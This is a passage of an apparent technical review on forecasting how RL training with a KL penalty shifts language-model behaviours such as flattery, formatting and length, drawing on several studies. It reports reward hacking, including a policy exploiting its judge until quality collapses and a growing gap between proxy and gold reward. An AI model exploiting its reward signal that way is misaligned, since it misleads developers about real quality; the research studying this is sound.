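How much the evaluator can claim depends on how wide the range is and whether it includes the reference share. If β is known to be 0.1, the evaluator can report that flattery will rise from 5% to between 8% and 18%. If β could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.1, the range becomes 8% to 96%, which is too wide to give a useful estimate. The evaluator can still predict that flattery will become more common and direct answers less common, because every range for flattery lies above its reference share of 5% and every range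 for direct answers lies below their reference share of 60%. For formatted answers, the range at β = 0.02 extends well above and below the reference share of 35%, so the evaluator cannot predict whether they will become more or less common.

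## How far trained policies have followed such predictions

The forecasts so far describe the tilted policy, which a real training run may not reach. Few experiments compare a forecast made only from scored samples with a policy trained afterwards. PoEM does not, because it starts from policies that are already trained. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test, using a linear approximation to the tilting formula. The papers discussed here are all preprints except for one company report, and most of the experiments use small models.

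### The linear forecast

Let f(y) measure some behaviour in response y. It could be the number of headers, or 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other. Write t = 1/β, and let E_t be the average under the policy tilted with strength t. Differentiating the average of f gives

dE_t[f]/dt = E_t[f · r] − E_t[f] · E_t[r] = Cov_t(f, r)

At t = 0 the tilted policy is the reference policy. For a weak tilt, the average of f therefore changes by about

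κ · Cov(f, r), with κ = 1/β

The covariance is computed across responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. If a developer switches rewards during training, the same argument gives a change of κ · Cov(f, Δr), where Δr is the new score minus the old one and the samples come from the current policy.

Early in training, the same expression holds with a different κ. Suppose each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(η · (r − r̄)) and renormalises, where η is the learning rate and r̄ is the prompt's average reward. One small step changes the average of f by about η · Cov(f, r), which Wang and colleagues identify with a term in George Price's 1970 equation for natural selection. After T steps, κ is about ηT. The KL penalty has no effect at first because the KL divergence is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference policy, so its gradient is zero.

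With the penalty included, the logarithm of π/π_ref for each response moves at a rate of η · (r − β · log(π/π_ref)), plus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. Starting from zero, it stays proportional to the reward, apart from a shared constant. After T steps the policy is therefore π_ref · exp(θr), renormalised, with

θ = (1 − e^(−ηβT))/β

This strength θ is close to ηT early in training and approaches 1/β late in training. In this idealised process, stopping early produces a tilted policy with temperature 1/θ, which is higher than β. A real network may not follow this path, because its updates don't act on each response separately.

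In the running example, the covariance between flattery and reward is 0.05 × (0.65 − 0.5425), or 0.0054. The table compares the linear forecast (with κ = 1/β) with exact tilting.

| β | Linear forecast for A, B and C | Exact tilting for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.345, 0.551, 0.104 | 0.338, 0.536, 0.126 |
| 0.05 | 0.090, 0.752, 0.158 | 0.143, 0.617, 0.240 |
| 0.02 | −0.675, 1.356, 0.319 | 0.004, 0.363, 0.632 |

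The linear forecast is close at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, it gives a negative share for direct answers and more than 100% for formatted ones, because it assumes the covariance stays the same however far the policy moves.

### Noise averages out, but so does useful information

The linear forecast uses scores without exponentiating them. If a judge returns r + ε, the measured covariance is Cov(f, r) + Cov(f, ε). For independent errors with mean zero, the second term is zero on average, and its standard deviation with N scored samples is about σ · sd(f)/√N. Suppose an evaluator scores 16 responses to each of 200 prompts like the one in the running example, once each, with σ = 0.06. The noise adds an error of about 0.00023 to the flattery covariance of 0.0054, or 4%. This percentage is the same at every β because κ multiplies both the covariance and its error. But in the exponential formula, the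 same noise inflates a candidate's expected weight by a factor of 90 at β = 0.02.

Unequal noise also does no systematic harm. Scoring noise of σ = 0.3 on one strategy and 0.1 on another multiplies the odds in the exponential formula by about 55 at β = 0.1, but doesn't change the expected covariance.

Scoring errors still matter when they affect every answer that uses the same strategy. If the judge overrates every flattering answer by 0.05, the covariance rises by 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0024, which is 44% of its correct value. As with exponential tilting, more samples don't reduce this error.

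The linear forecast is robust to noise because it uses only each strategy's mean score and ignores the spread around it. However, some of that spread can reflect real differences in quality. In the variant of the running example where direct answers vary most in quality, exact tilting at β = 0.05 gives direct answers a 64% share, while the linear forecast predicts 9%.

Spread first appears in the next term of the expansion, Cov(f, (r − r̄)²)/(2β²). In the original example at β = 0.1, adding this term raises the forecast for flattery from 10.4% to 12.6%, which matches the exact answer to one decimal place. But because the term squares the scores, it also reintroduces the bias that arises when a judge is noisier on some strategies than on others.

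### A test on 54 training runs

Wang and colleagues prepared six parent policies from a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, training each for 600 steps on a learned reward model and another 50 on a retrained copy of that reward model. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, scored them with several edited reward models, and computed all their forecasts before continuing training. They had fixed the analysis plan in advance.

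The edits changed the reward model's scoring of four features: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of external resources. Each edit shifted the preference labels on pairs of responses that differed only in one feature, so that retraining would raise or lower the reward for that feature. A placebo reward model was retrained the same way with unshifted labels. Applying the eight edited models and the placebo to each of six parents gave 54 runs of 200 steps. The runs used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the prompt's other samples from each sample's reward and doesn't divide by their standard deviation.

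The rival forecast measured each feature's effect on the score as the average fall in score after deleting that feature from a response, then combined the changes in these effects with the covariances between features. This works only if the edit changes the value of features on the list and the reward model adds those values up. The actual reward model did not add them up. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, and deleting all three lowered it by 0.485.

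In two of the eight edits, responses grew until 48% and 30%, respectively, reached the length limit, and a rule set beforehand excluded both edits from the main analysis. The remaining six edits and four features gave 24 changes to predict. The covariance forecast had the same sign for every parent in 20 of them, and all 20 signs were correct after 200 steps.

The price forecast also predicted all 20 directions correctly, so the two methods differ in how well they predict the sizes of the changes. For headers, list markers and length, Wang and colleagues measured the share of the response explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared forecast error to the squared observed change. The covariance forecast explained 82% and the price forecast 50%. With the two excluded edits restored, the covariance forecast explained 83% and the price forecast 15%.

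| Feature | Explained by covariance | Explained by prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |

Most of the gap comes from length, which has no reward estimate of its own because it can't be removed from a response without changing other features. An edit that rewards headers may also reward longer responses, since these tend to contain headers. The score difference Δr includes this side effect, but the list of estimates for individual features does not.

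These percentages somewhat overstate the accuracy of both methods, because Wang and colleagues fitted κ to the same runs. In a stricter test, they kept the fitted κ and predicted the effect of replacing the reward model with a better one, a change that developers make in practice. They tried three replacements, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 preference pairs, compared with 3,000 for the original. The forecast got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the response, but with one replacement, the policy added about 3.5 times the predicted number of headers.

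The forecast also worked under GRPO. Wang and colleagues divided each score by its standard deviation within the prompt before computing the covariance, to allow for GRPO's normalisation. The forecast got all 22 stable directions right and explained 75% of the response. The unadjusted covariance did equally well after 200 steps, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer either version.

Together, these runs are good evidence for the linear form. They don't test how well it predicts when scores are noisy, because the same fixed reward models supplied both the forecast scores and the training rewards. They also don't compare the linear form with full exponential tilting.

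### The fitted strength was far below 1/β

The runs used β = 0.005, so κ would be 200 at the optimum. After 200 steps, the fitted values of κ were 47 for headers, 41 for list markers and 49 for length. These values are for standardised rewards, where one unit is one standard deviation of the original reward model's scores.

If we use these values as tilting strengths, scoring errors do far less damage than the ideal formula predicts. In the pairwise formula, an error of e in the margin between two candidates multiplies their odds by exp(κe).

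| Error in the margin | Factor on the odds at κ = 200 | Factor on the odds at κ = 47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 110 |

A strength of 47 corresponds to an effective β of about 0.021. An evaluator who used the configured 0.005 would predict much larger changes than these runs produced and would trust small margins far too much. Even at the fitted strength, a scoring error of 0.1 can reverse a prediction.

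κ is a coefficient from a linear fit, so a value below 1/β does not by itself show that a run stopped short of its optimum. In the running example at β = 0.02, where 1/β is 50, the exact tilted policy loses so many direct answers that a linear fit to that change gives κ = 23. The growth in flattery gives κ = 108. Saturation near 0% or 100% and changes in the covariance both alter the fitted value, even when the policy has converged perfectly.

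Rare behaviours may also need their own κ. Only 3% of the parents' responses contained a resource list, and the fitted κ for that feature was 3.9, less than a tenth of the others. With one κ for the four features other than length, the covariance forecast explained 38% of the response and the price forecast 69%. Wang and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the covariance forecast regained a small advantage when each feature had its own κ. But using a κ fitted to common formatting habits to forecast a behaviour as rare as flattery could overestimate the change many times over.

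### Varying the penalty

To find out whether training was approaching the penalised optimum, Wang and colleagues repeated one edit at three values of β. The edit raised the reward for headers and list markers, and training continued for 400 steps from each of three parents. By the formula for θ, the change in formatting should rise quickly and then level off:

change after T steps = A · (1 − e^(−T/τ))

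If runs approach the tilted optimum, the final change A and the time constant τ should both be proportional to 1/β, while the initial slope should not depend on β. If runs were still far from it, the change would keep growing at a rate unrelated to β. The table gives the fitted values, with A measured in formatting elements per response.

| β | Final change A | Time constant τ, in steps | Initial slope per step |
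|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial slope hardly depends on β, as predicted. The change also levels off, and at a lower value when the penalty is stronger. But quadrupling β cut A only to about half, rather than the predicted quarter.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that training contains a hidden pull towards the starting policy, equivalent to an extra KL coefficient β₀. This pull could come from finite step sizes or from limits on the size of updates. Replacing β with β + β₀ and using β₀ = 0.0065 for all three curves fits them about as well as fitting each one separately, and far better than using β₀ = 0. The estimate is imprecise, since fits to individual parents gave values from 0.0034 to 0.0186.

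This extra term would explain only part of the low κ. At β = 0.005, it gives a κ of 1/0.0115, or 87, which is still about twice the fitted values. Stopping early does not obviously explain the rest, because with a fitted time constant of 28 steps, the runs should have almost levelled off by step 200. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the linear approximation fails over large changes.

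In the next test, the conjecture held in only one of two cases. Wang and colleagues shifted the training labels by equal amounts in opposite directions, producing one reward model that valued formatting more and another that valued it less. After the increase in value, the data again suggested a hidden term, though a smaller one of 0.0029. After the cut, the best estimate of the term was zero. At β = 0.02, the cut led the policy to remove about 0.9 times as much formatting as the ordinary penalised optimum predicts, while the increase produced only roughly a third of the forecast change, even though that forecast included β₀. At β = 0.00125, the policy responded to the cut differently, and every response grew to the length limit.

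Part of the explanation is that the covariance changes during training. Wang and colleagues sampled the policies again at step 400 and recomputed it. At β = 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting had grown to 2.08 times its original value. At β = 0.005, it had reversed, so the reward model built to discourage formatting now favoured it relative to the placebo. They don't know why. A change of sign can't be predicted from the original samples with any choice of κ.

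### Rankings that reversed

Developers often want to know how an edit will change the policy and whether the change will be an improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore applied the covariance forecast to the gap between the reward being optimised (the proxy) and a gold reward, the average score from two stronger reward models. Each response has its own gap value, so the gap can replace f in the formula. A growing gap means that the policy is earning reward without improving by the gold standard.

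Over steps 20 to 30, the Spearman correlation between the forecast and observed changes in the gap across the six edits was 0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order). By steps 160 to 200, it had fallen to −0.77. The edit that lowered the value of headers and raised that of list markers had reduced the gap most in the early window, but by the end it had increased the gap most.

The forecast ranking was correct early in training but wrong later, because the observed ranking reversed. A 30-step pilot run would therefore have misled the developers too. The ranking also reversed in a repeat with equal initial reward spreads and in the runs with GRPO. The ranking of the three replacement reward models stayed the same throughout, as forecast.

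Wang and colleagues noticed afterwards that the gap grew most where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, especially after cuts to the value of headers. In the later test with equal increases and cuts, policies did move further after cuts, but their gold reward did not fall correspondingly. The cause of the reversal remains unclear, and the correlations are based on only six edits.

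They also applied the method to 13 reward changes from their earlier work, whose outcomes they already knew. The correlations were 0.91 to 0.99 for the gap over the first 150 steps, but only 0.28 to 0.51 for gold reward alone.

They advise estimating κ from a previous edit in the same training pipeline, monitoring the KL divergence, and repeating the sampling and scoring at a checkpoint. Sampling, scoring and training the reward models took under 100 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 2,950 for the reported training runs.

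### Behaviours too rare to be learned

A covariance describes the average update, but a training run learns from a finite number of samples. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* tests how often a rare behaviour must succeed before training picks it up. In its puzzle, a key normally opens a chest on 80% of tries, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only a different tool works. After two failures with the key, switching tools on the last attempt wins 57% of the time and trying the key again wins 35%, so a policy that maximises reward would switch.

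The researchers trained small models on nine million scripted games, controlling how often the games showed the switch, and applied GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. RL even cut the starting model's small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key usually works and training kept rewarding its use. The tilting formula predicts that switching should instead take over as β approaches zero.

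What predicted success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt at problem i does so with probability q_i, a group of N attempts contains such a win with probability

1 − (1 − q_i)^N

The expected count is the sum of these probabilities over all the groups in a run, and calculating it requires only the starting model. Across 400 runs, the share that learned the switch was 10% at an expected count of about 10, 50% at about 35, and 90% at about 80.

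If a behaviour appears and succeeds in 5% of attempts, about a third of groups of eight contain a success, so it takes 104 groups to reach an expected 35 successful ones. At 0.1%, it takes about 4,400. These figures only illustrate the formula, because the threshold of 35 is, according to the paper, specific to its puzzle and training recipe. Further experiments with lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many successful groups.

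With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. Most outcomes were all-or-nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch on none of the nine test rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. Near the threshold, a single predicted share would describe few actual runs, so an evaluator would do better to report the probability that a run learns the behaviour.

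Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found a similar limit in larger models. They rewarded a model only if it produced a particular film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model that initially produced it about 0.5% of the time never did. The two models also differ in other ways, but the researchers changed the starting probability directly as well. Fine-tuning a model on the quotation beforehand made RL succeed quickly, and fine-tuning against it made RL fail.

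Clay and colleagues report that rewards with partial credit can overcome this limit. A score for similarity to the quotation gives the model something to improve even when no sample is fully correct. This creates a different problem for forecasters, because training can then produce behaviour that never appears in the original candidate pool.

Neither paper tests the exponential formula or its linear form, since neither uses scored samples to predict how far a behaviour will move. Their results apply most directly to rewards that few responses earn. A reward model that gives every answer a graded score provides some signal in almost every group, though training still can't reinforce a flattering answer that is never sampled.

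### Policies the model cannot represent

Even with unlimited samples, a network may be unable to represent the tilted policy. Dymetman (2026) examines this problem for pass/fail rewards in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. As β approaches zero, the tilted policy approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the starting model restricted to correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged.

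His example is small enough to calculate exactly. A sequence consists of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the last symbol equals the first. There are 27 possible sequences, nine of them correct, and the starting model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The policy being trained must choose the third symbol based only on the second, so it can't reliably copy the first unless the second repeats it.

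The tilting formula's predictions were about right for the optimised policy's success rate but badly wrong for which correct answers it gave. At β = 0.2 the formula gives a success rate of 99%, with nearly half of all outputs on the six correct sequences whose middle symbol differs from the other two. The optimised policy also succeeded almost every time, but it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1 it produced 000 97% of the time.

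Dymetman measured the damage by total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for any event. With a weak penalty (a small β), the optimised policy ended at a distance of 0.67 from the filtered model, although a policy with the same restriction can come within about 0.37. The more distant policy scored higher on the penalised objective because it succeeded more often, and when β is small, a slightly higher success rate outweighs a large loss of variety.

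Removing the restriction let the policy represent the filtered model, but gradient ascent from the starting model still collapsed onto a few sequences when β was small. So the choice of policy class and the path of optimisation can each cause the failure.

This calculation tests the end point of the exponential formula with exact rewards, gradients and probabilities. It involves no language model and can't show how large the effect is in practice. Large networks are far more flexible than the toy policy, but Dymetman notes that researchers suspect even a simple requirement, such as including a certain word, can produce a filtered model that these networks can't match.

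### Rewards and models that change during development

Developers of large models rarely train on one fixed reward until convergence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 501-billion-parameter model, partly by using GRPO to improve conversation. A judge compared each answer with a fixed answer from another model and gave one of five grades, and the reward also penalized length. The policy's answer appeared in the same position every time for a given prompt, so any bias the judge had toward the first or second answer became an offset that cancelled within the group.

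In the first version of this recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. In the second, quality levelled off early. Quality improved throughout training only in the final version, which had stronger judges, stronger comparison answers and fixes for the exploits. A forecast based on the first judge's scores would have applied to a reward that the developers later replaced.

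Reflection also found that two starting checkpoints with the same initial conversation score improved at very different speeds under an identical RL recipe. A difference in reward variance, which Razin and colleagues linked to training speed, could explain this. The linear forecast also predicts a larger gain when reward variance is higher, because setting f equal to r makes the expected gain κ · Var(r). Reflection doesn't say whether reward variance caused the difference.

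All these figures come from the developer, and none of them tests either form of the tilting formula. Reflection's automated comparison predicted that people would prefer Beam to a rival model 56.5% of the time, and human raters did so 56.3% of the time. This close match doesn't test the formula, because the comparison judged answers from the finished model and did not use the starting model's samples to predict what training would produce.

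A forecast for the conversation run would also describe only a teacher of the released model, not the released model itself. Reflection trained one teacher for conversation and another for reasoning and software tasks, then trained the released model to imitate one or the other depending on the task. Reflection says the released model broadly recovers the performance of both teachers, with some gaps remaining.
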